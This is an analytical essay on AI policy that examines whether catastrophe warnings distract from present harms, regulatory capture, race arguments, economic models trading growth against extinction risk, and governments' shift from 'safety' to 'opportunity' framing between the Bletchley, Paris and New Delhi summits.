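### Do warnings distract from present harms?

The complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms became common after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors and disputes their position. The critics are concerned about harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

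*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from the harms AI is already causing. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real news in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

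The headlines about existential risk made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount that could have been chance in the third. It should have fallen if the distraction theory were right. Across all the groups, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

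In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment had a larger sample and found no such drop, so the result was probably a fluke.

This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines crowd out readers' other worries, but weaker evidence about parliaments. A person can rate two dangers higher at the same time, but a committee has limited hours, and time spent on rogue AI leaves less for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments don't show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,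 who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry fought the AI Act's regulation of the most advanced general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to catastrophic risk. One expert interviewed for the paper described attempts to raise the thresholds of computing power so that fewer models would count as advanced. This lobbying is hard to reconcile with a plan to replace rules on present harms with rules on future ones, because companies with that plan should have welcomed duties on these models.

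### Do warnings produce rules that protect large firms?

The classic theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* explains that this is easy because a few firms gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses so little that hardly anyone fights it. On this theory, Altman's proposed licence was a *moat*, a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors.

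His proposal to spare small firms counts against that reading. He told the senators that the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google". But a licence required above a certain level of capability would burden a start-up just as it became a serious rival. OpenAI also said it already tested extensively and brought in outside experts, so a law requiring both might have required little extra work from it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices made law because competitors would then have to match them.

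Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than Stigler did, as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, whether the rules are too weak or too strict. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly American, from government, universities and civil society. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that capture would bring weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that the companies' aim was to protect themselves from competitors. One said that AI companies had yet to make their products commercially successful, and the other said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

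The first of those reasons is less convincing now that frontier developers have large businesses to protect. Seventeen interviews are also a small sample, and outsiders may not know what companies ask for in private. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. The opposite finding would have helped that paper's case against a central AI regulator.

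The companies' conduct after 2023 also fits the concern about weak rules better than the theory that they wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. OpenAI had asked for mandatory licences, but it opposed California's SB 1047 the following year, proposed only voluntary tests in 2025 and supported binding audits again in 2026. Anthropic moved towards stricter rules, first urging California not to legislate too prescriptively and later recommending mandatory tests to the White House. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says large parts of the industry persuaded government to follow industry expertise and then fought even the narrow requirements of SB 1047.

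In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) suggest how safety work could help companies avoid binding rules. Developers publish safety frameworks, which promise certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The companies present these tests as rigorous enough to rely on, but also call the science of testing "nascent" and say it needs more research before governments write detailed laws. That research makes the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for leaving the frameworks voluntary. Yew and Judge quote OpenAI using the word "nascent" in 2023 and Anthropic using it in its response to SB 1047.

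This undermines Kayser-Bril's contrast with tobacco. He thinks AI companies have dropped the old plea for more research, but Yew and Judge show two of them making a version of it about the risks they warn of. The plea isn't necessarily dishonest. Tests for dangerous capabilities were immature in 2023 and 2024, and writing a bad test into law could have done harm. Yew and Judge claim only that the safety work can also hold off regulation, not that it is ineffective. The weakness of the companies' argument is that it could justify delay indefinitely, since a young science can always benefit from more research.

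The companies that oppose regulation most openly seldom rely on warnings of catastrophe. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* lists Marc Andreessen, IBM and Meta among those lobbying against regulation, and IBM's lobbyist complained of "regulatory over-reach". Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence over AI rules and for the arguments used to justify it. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of the articles) and that it is red tape (15 percent), followed by appeals to the national interest. The coding took a lot of judgement. Before they conferred, the two readers of each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms of influence for only 21 of the 100. A quarter of the articles were also ones the researchers had collected because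 they dealt with capture. Still, the leading arguments against rules are about growth and national strength, which makes it hard to call danger the industry's main message.

Accusations of regulatory capture can also be a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate figures who make them, and cite Andreessen and his firm among their examples. If every warning were a ploy by large companies to hurt small ones, it would be right to reject safety bills, which these investors already want to do.

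### Dangerous, therefore we must build it first

A company can promise gains and warn of disaster at the same time. Altman told the Senate that AI might one day help cure cancer, that it carried serious risks and that government intervention would be "critical". In the same hearing, he asked for a regulator and gave an argument against one. When a senator asked what could go wrong with a new agency, the first danger Altman named was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

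The race argument links the two messages, and it is stronger if AI is dangerous. If somebody will build AI whatever we do, it should be someone careful, so a warning that would normally support slowing down becomes a reason to hurry. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the political form of this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments remove safeguards in the hope that dominance in AI will make them secure. He argues that a race without safeguards endangers all the racers.

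The argument can fail even if the company really is more careful than its rival. Suppose a careful developer has a 50 percent chance of building a powerful system first, with a 4 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, while its rival's system would carry a 10 percent risk. The overall risk is 7 percent. By cutting its testing, the careful developer can raise its chance of being first to 70 percent. If that raises the risk from its own system to 5 percent, the overall risk falls to 6.5 percent, so hurrying makes everyone safer. If it raises the risk from its own system to 6 percent, the overall risk rises to 7.2 percent. And if the rival also cuts its testing, so that each is again equally likely to be first, the overall risk must be higher than the original 7 percent.

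These numbers are invented, but they show that someone making the argument needs to establish how much safety the company gives up by hurrying and whether its rivals would hurry in response. The kind of catastrophe also matters. Who builds the AI first matters a great deal if the fear is that a hostile government will use it as a weapon, but much less if the fear is that nobody will be able to control it.

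Every developer can make this argument about itself, including the ones that the others consider reckless. That makes a pause hard to win, because each company can say that holding back would help a worse competitor. The argument doesn't weaken the case for mandatory testing in the same way, because a government that wants the careful developer to win still has to find out which developer is careful.

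## Are the promised gains a good reason for fewer safety rules?

The promise of large gains counts against a safety rule only if the rule would noticeably reduce those gains and the loss would outweigh the danger the rule removes. Economists have studied both questions.

### How large are the gains likely to be?

Forecasts of AI's benefits differ widely. OpenAI put the possible economic gain from AI infrastructure at more than 5 percent in three years, and Dario Amodei has written of fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time by the savings on each task.

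Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what AI will be used for. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones distinguishes AI that helps make goods from AI that helps make ideas. If AI only does existing tasks more cheaply, the gain can't exceed the savings on those tasks. If it does research, the supply of human researchers no longer limits growth, and discoveries may come faster and faster.

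In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses annual growth of 10 percent as his optimistic case, compared with the roughly 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. Over twenty years, an economy grows to about 1.5 times its original size at 2 percent and nearly seven times at 10 percent. Jones calls the 10 percent rate extraordinary and says he chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

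Acemoglu based his estimate on the AI of 2023, and capabilities have advanced very fast since then. The measured effects on output, company profits and jobs lag far behind. The forecasts could still be right. Jones cites earlier work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues which suggests that growth could even slow at first while firms reorganise, as it did with electricity. But a legislator who gives up a safety rule today is relying on a forecast, because most of the promised growth has yet to appear in the statistics.

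An advocate who assumes world-changing AI when discussing growth should assume it when discussing safety too. Jones points out that the gains and the dangers are correlated, since an AI able to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten human survival. If Acemoglu's estimate is right, safety rules put little growth at risk, though there may also be less to fear. If the developers are right, both the potential gains and the dangers are much greater.

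### What do frontier safety rules cost?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws aimed at the safety of frontier models. Both use annual revenue of more than $500 million to define a large developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

One of the higher estimates of the paperwork comes from a critic. *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that supporters of such laws play down the expense. Its author asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their first-year estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. Even at $300 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $840,000, which is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million. Asking chatbots is a rough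 method, but even a cost several times higher would be small for a company of that size.

It is even smaller compared with the cost of the models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training programme in 2026, and projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites a cost of up to €400,000 for some systems to comply with the EU's AI Act, and elsewhere an overhead of up to 17 percent of development costs. These costs would be a serious burden for a small firm. But €400,000 is 17 percent of about €2.4 million, which is around a hundredth of what a frontier model costs, so a frontier developer would hardly notice the same bill. Neither estimate is specific to rules about catastrophic risk.

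Companies' behaviour also suggests that they can tolerate such rules. In August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Gounardes and Bores (2025), who sponsored the RAISE Act, said in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that this disproved the claim that safeguards like theirs were impossible to follow or bad for business. The signatures are evidence that companies can follow such safeguards, but weaker evidence that they would choose to, because the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign the code.

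A rule that delays a finished model could cost far more than the paperwork it requires, because expensive chips earn less than they might and customers are kept waiting. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the cost of delay under a much stricter policy than any state has passed. The policy combines a cap on the monthly risk of losing control of AI, set at around 1 percent, with a promise that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Without better safety methods, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous for the cap.

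Under Gan's main policy, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, starting late. Because computing power in the scenario quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use some of the rest to continue the safety research.

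In one version of this policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. That version assumes safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. If the research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the version with the smallest loss begins with seven and a half months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

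Gan based the inputs on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is unusually worried about AI, so the 75 percent is an assumption. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and if its productivity is below a certain level, no policy could keep both promises. The calculation accounts for rivals only through the one-year deadline. Even so, the exercise gives a sense of scale. A severe slowdown could deprive customers of a noticeable share of what AI offers them over five years, whereas the direct cost of existing state laws is closer to negligible.

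### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if a safety rule would reduce growth, it may still be worth having, depending on how much people value extra income compared with staying alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* is about this trade-off.

Jones starts from the value that US agencies place on a life when they decide on safety measures. This is around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each remaining year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

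He then needs a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists call *risk aversion*. At a value of 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption brings the same increase in wellbeing, however rich people already are. At 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, so a person who can already buy nearly everything they want gains little from becoming ten times richer.

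The idea fits into one step. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption tenfold with probability 1 − p and kills everyone with probability p. Set present consumption at 1, the wellbeing it brings at 6, and death at 0. Wellbeing at consumption c is then:

- 6 + ln c, with logarithmic utility
- 7 − 1/c, with risk aversion of 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²), with risk aversion of 3

The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) times the wellbeing from tenfold consumption exceeds 6. With risk aversion of 2, tenfold consumption brings wellbeing of 6.9, so the highest acceptable p is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13 percent. The highest acceptable p is about 28 percent with logarithmic utility and about 8 percent with risk aversion of 3.

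These are large risks, and someone who believes the true figure is 5 percent could conclude that AI should go ahead. In a survey of more than 2,500 researchers, which Jones cites in a later paper, the median estimate for the risk of existential catastrophe was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

But a legislature voting on testing requirements is deciding whether to accept slightly smaller gains for slightly less danger, not whether to have AI at all. Suppose a rule cuts the gain from tenfold to eightfold, which is a large loss, and the risk without the rule is 5 percent. With risk aversion of 2, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 4.65 percent. With logarithmic utility, it must lower the risk to about 2.4 percent.

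The 90-day wait in the hypothetical bill described earlier would cost much less. If consumption grows at 10 percent a year, a one-off 90-day delay leaves it about 2.4 percent lower at any later date than it would be without the delay. The table shows how far each rule would have to reduce a 5 percent risk to be worth its cost in consumption.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk for a tenfold gain | Cut in risk needed if the rule reduces the gain to eightfold | Cut in risk needed if the rule causes a 90-day delay |
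|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 28% | 2.6 percentage points | 0.28 percentage points |
| 2 | 13% | 0.35 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |
| 3 | 8% | 0.04 percentage points | 0.004 percentage points |

A person can therefore accept the whole case for building AI and still support strict rules. With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the highest acceptable risk only from 13 to about 14 percent, because utility has an upper limit and tenfold consumption already brings people close to it. Logarithmic utility, which corresponds to risk aversion of 1, has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses risk aversion values above 1.

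In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an AI that adds 10 percent to consumption each year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With higher risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, it is best not to start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Nobody can measure the real risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 2, which is a good reason to distrust confident policy conclusions drawn from such a model in either direction.

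Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will be developed and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

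The answer also depends on how well spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which no amount of spending could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Even when spending is this inefficient, the best level is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1 percent, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. But in a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

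Those zeros point to the most serious objection to safety rules, which is that a rule can make companies fill in forms without making their models any safer. Such a rule isn't worth even one employee's salary. That objection doesn't depend on the promise of growth, though, and the remedy is a better rule.

Jones counts only people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if we set aside concern for the distant future.

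### What if delay costs lives?

The case for speed is much stronger when the promised gain is longer life. In his 2023 manifesto, Marc Andreessen calls it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back. The accusation is exaggerated, but the reasoning behind it deserves an answer, because if a cure is delayed by a year, some people will die who could have been saved.

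Jones's own work supports part of this argument. Extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, but an extra year of life doesn't in the same way. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both affect the chance of being alive. In his second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, which would raise annual growth from 2 to 10 percent. With risk aversion of 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 percent.

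Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the risk a planner should accept. If AI brings only wealth, the planner should accept less risk, because more is at stake. If AI also lengthens life, the planner may accept a risk of more than 90 percent in some versions of the model, because every later generation would also live longer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest version of the case. He is an unexpected advocate for speed, because he did much to introduce the idea of extinction risk from AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reverses a well-known warning by writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will die of a heart condition without it.

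His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. They would have about 1,400 if it succeeded and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The limit is this high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

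Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, since they can't wait as long or have less to lose. Jones similarly finds that people on low incomes should be more willing to take risks for economic growth. This argument is uncomfortable for well-off people who want to slow AI down, but it assumes that the gains would reach the poor, which a faster launch doesn't guarantee.

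Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the argument in *Import AI 445* (2026), an issue of his newsletter.

### How much delay is too much?

Delaying AI postpones its gains for everyone who lives to see them, while human extinction would eliminate both the gains and the people. But some people will die during a delay whom earlier gains could have saved, so the two losses can be compared in lives.

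At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15 million people die in 90 days, or 0.2 percent of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that a new model would end all death on the day of its release. A 90-day test would then save more lives than the delay lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.7 percent. Real models do much less, and Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then have to reach people all over the world. If a model could prevent one death in ten, the test would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.02 percentage points.

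Delays can add up, however. If ten generations of models each waited 90 days, and work on the next could not start until the wait ended, the total delay would be about two and a half years. The tests would together have to reduce the risk by nearly 2 percentage points to justify the deaths in the generous case. This is a sound argument for testing a model while its successor is in development, and for ending a test early when the results are good.

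Waiting can also make the launch itself safer. Jones leaves this out of his main calculations but says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

Bostrom also accounts for safety progress, and his conclusions are then far more moderate than one would expect from the 97 percent figure. When the initial risk is low, he favours launching almost at once. When it is higher, the best delay is longer, though usually only a few years. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reflects his expectation that a pause will be most useful late, once researchers have the finished system and can probe it directly.

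Bostrom's basic timing model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. To match an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. The actual rate is about one in 130 (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today will die decades from now.

If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months. With the actual death rate, it gives roughly ten years, even allowing for the ageing of today's population. That result assumes steady safety progress for a whole decade, which is optimistic. In Bostrom's later models, safety research slows after an early burst, which shortens the best delay again. The 97 percent limit is unaffected because it compares launching now with never launching.

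One of Bostrom's more elaborate models comes close to an argument for mandatory testing. In it, nobody knows at first how dangerous the AI system is, but tests provide clues. The best policy is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, which a launch date fixed in advance cannot do. Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. A company that has made only a voluntary commitment can break it when a test goes badly.

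Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and use up the public's patience, or push development into military programmes and less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous leap when development resumes. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban. Most of these dangers apply far more to a general halt than to a test that a safe model can pass. Two do apply to ordinary safety rules, which might turn into box-ticking or drive work abroad. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy, so a lobbyist who cites it against a testing law is claiming more than he does.

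### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for considering only the interests of people alive today and leaving future generations for later work. He regards this as an evasion, because the choice of what to study first still influences readers, including the heads of AI companies. He also doubts that most people want what they should want according to Bostrom's model. He thinks the average person would not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent, or even 1 percent chance of being killed in an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

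Haggstrom offers no survey to support this, and some people who are dying might well answer differently. But his demand for consent doesn't depend on the exact number. A heart patient chooses the operation and takes the risk alone, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence takes the risk for everyone, including people who would have refused. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes that developers should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

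Jones, Gan and Bostrom all ask what would be best for society or humanity, but companies make many of the decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares rival developers with an imaginary planner who counts everyone's gains and losses, and finds that competition pushes the developers to take more risk.

Even a company without rivals would have reason to take too much risk. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent chance of killing every American is an expected loss of about $34 trillion. Shareholders can't lose more than the price of their shares, and no court could collect damages afterward. The executives would die too, but each one's life is a tiny part of the total loss, and a successful launch could bring them wealth and fame that nobody else would share. Jones concludes that AI companies' decisions have "huge externalities", or large effects on people outside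 the decision, and that leaving the matter to the market is almost certainly inefficient. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

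## How did governments take up the language of opportunity?

Governments' views of AI matter a great deal if companies left to the market would take too much risk. In November 2023, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a later summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

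### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) argued that such conferences are often "too risk averse" and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies, and promised laws that would treat "big tech, little tech and all other developers" equally. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had popularised the term "little tech" in 2024 as a name for the start-ups it wanted Washington to protect. Vance adopted the investors' case for light rules but rejected some of the developers' warnings, complaining that too many industry leaders "miss the point" when they talk about AI replacing workers.

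Business groups were pleased with Vance's speech. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" that matched the Chamber's own goals. The R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, also welcomed Vance's rejection of European-style regulation.

Other governments had begun to change their emphasis before Vance spoke. France had already named its event the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Opportunity had also always been part of how governments talked about AI. The Bletchley declaration began with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and Joe Biden's administration summed up its policy as "seizing the promise and managing the risks", a phrase it repeated in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).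 Vance still emphasised AI's promise but largely dropped the language about managing its risks.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration. Britain objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address the threat AI poses to national security. Its refusal was therefore partly a complaint that the summit had neglected safety, although it looked like a retreat from safety.

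A year later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) approved of the summits' progress from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He thought that too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear", and that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He accepted that rules are needed to earn public trust, but his examples were protecting children, workers and intellectual property and preventing censorship, and he didn't mention catastrophic risk.

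Kratsios also spent much of the speech promoting a programme to export American AI, with new support from the government's development-finance and export-credit agencies for countries that buy it. A government whose companies lead the market has a commercial reason to describe AI as an opportunity when it speaks abroad.

The United States did sign the summit's non-binding New Delhi Declaration, along with Britain, the EU, China, Iran and Russia, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. Safety had been the reason for the meeting at Bletchley, but in this declaration "secure and trusted AI" is one of seven "pillars", which also include economic growth, AI for science and wider access to AI resources.

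### Britain's growth plan and the renamed institutes

Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. The Labour government had commissioned it soon after winning the 2024 election on a promise of faster growth. Its author was Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit for the previous, Conservative government.

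Clifford made 50 recommendations, and ministers said they would take all of them forward. He proposed special zones where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster, a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, and annual reports from regulators on how they had helped AI-driven growth. He also recommended that the government continue to support and expand its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models.

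A month later, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as the use of AI for cyberattacks, fraud and making chemical or biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

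In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI later wanted companies to work with CAISI voluntarily in return for relief from state laws. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer hold innovators back. However, the centre continued to make voluntary testing agreements with developers and to study cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to evaluate rival countries' AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

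Both institutes changed their work on catastrophic risk less than their new names suggest. They cut back more on work on biased algorithms. The American centre also now has to look for faults in American models while defending the companies that make them from foreign regulators, which gives it a reason to play down bad results.

### Did the companies write the Action Plan?

Governments may have learned this language from the companies, or the companies may have adapted to governments. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 offers a way to check, because developers had sent the White House their requests that March. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* summarises the plan's message as that winning the AI race is a national security and economic imperative. The table compares some of the companies' main requests with the plan's contents.

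| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Override state rules on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | No override, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds |
| Remove barriers to rapid AI deployment | Anthropic | A search for federal rules that hinder AI, and faster adoption by agencies |
| More electricity and faster permits | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Both |
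| Support open models | Meta | Strong support |
| Tighten controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Location checks on advanced chips and wider controls on chip-making equipment |
| Build up the government's capacity to test models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Testing led by CAISI in partnership with developers |
| Require developers to test for critical security risks | Anthropic | No requirement |
| Protect training on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google | Nothing |

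The companies got much of what they asked for, but the timing suggests that the administration already wanted many of the same things. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation. In Paris, a month before the companies' submissions, Vance announced that the coming plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". Google took at least one phrase from the government. Its submission, which Abiri quotes, welcomed the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", the wording of an order Trump had signed in January.

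The companies also had the least success when they wanted something the administration did not already support. Anthropic did not get the mandatory tests it wanted. OpenAI and Google got nothing in the plan on copyright, though Trump took their side in his speech at its launch. Even an apparent success could have little effect. In the same month that the plan called for stronger export controls, the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China.

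Submissions are probably not the industry's most important channel of influence. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Kratsios, a former executive at the AI company Scale AI, both signed the plan's introduction. Officials with such backgrounds know what the industry wants without reading its submissions. They may also have believed in light regulation long before they took office, which makes it hard to separate the industry's influence from their own convictions.

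The plan's contents were also more cautious than its language. The plan called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Neither measure required a frontier developer to delay a model.

### What legislators said

Lawmakers in many countries prefer promoting AI to restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg classified parliamentary speeches on AI and work. Of the responses proposed in those speeches, 55.2 percent involved enabling or investing in AI, 21.8 percent regulating or restricting it, 20.6 percent training workers and 2.3 percent compensating those who lose out.

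Even the 21.8 percent figure overstates support for restriction. In a more exploratory analysis, the researchers grouped the speeches by topic. The largest topic within regulation was copyright and protection for the media and creative industries, at 36.1 percent, while another 23.7 percent concerned rules meant to be compatible with innovation. The largest topic within enablement was growth and national investment, at 39.1 percent, so support for AI was not simply a wish to leave companies alone.

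Legislators in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany lean strongly toward presenting AI as an opportunity, while threat is more prominent in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy. This pattern fits the theory that governments wanted growth anyway. If American developers were the main source of the opportunity frame, it would probably be strongest in the United States, where they have the most at stake. However, the companies also lobby abroad, and Taiwan's economy depends heavily on making chips.

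The greater optimism of governing parties can also support either theory. Ministers have to answer for the economy, so they have reason to promise growth from AI. They are also the people companies most want to lobby. The study can't settle which theory is right. Its main results on framing combine 2023 to 2026, so they also don't show whether legislators became more optimistic over time. Speeches about jobs may also reveal little about what the same legislators think about engineered pandemics.

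In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight, about 15 hours in all, that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies build it in line with American values.

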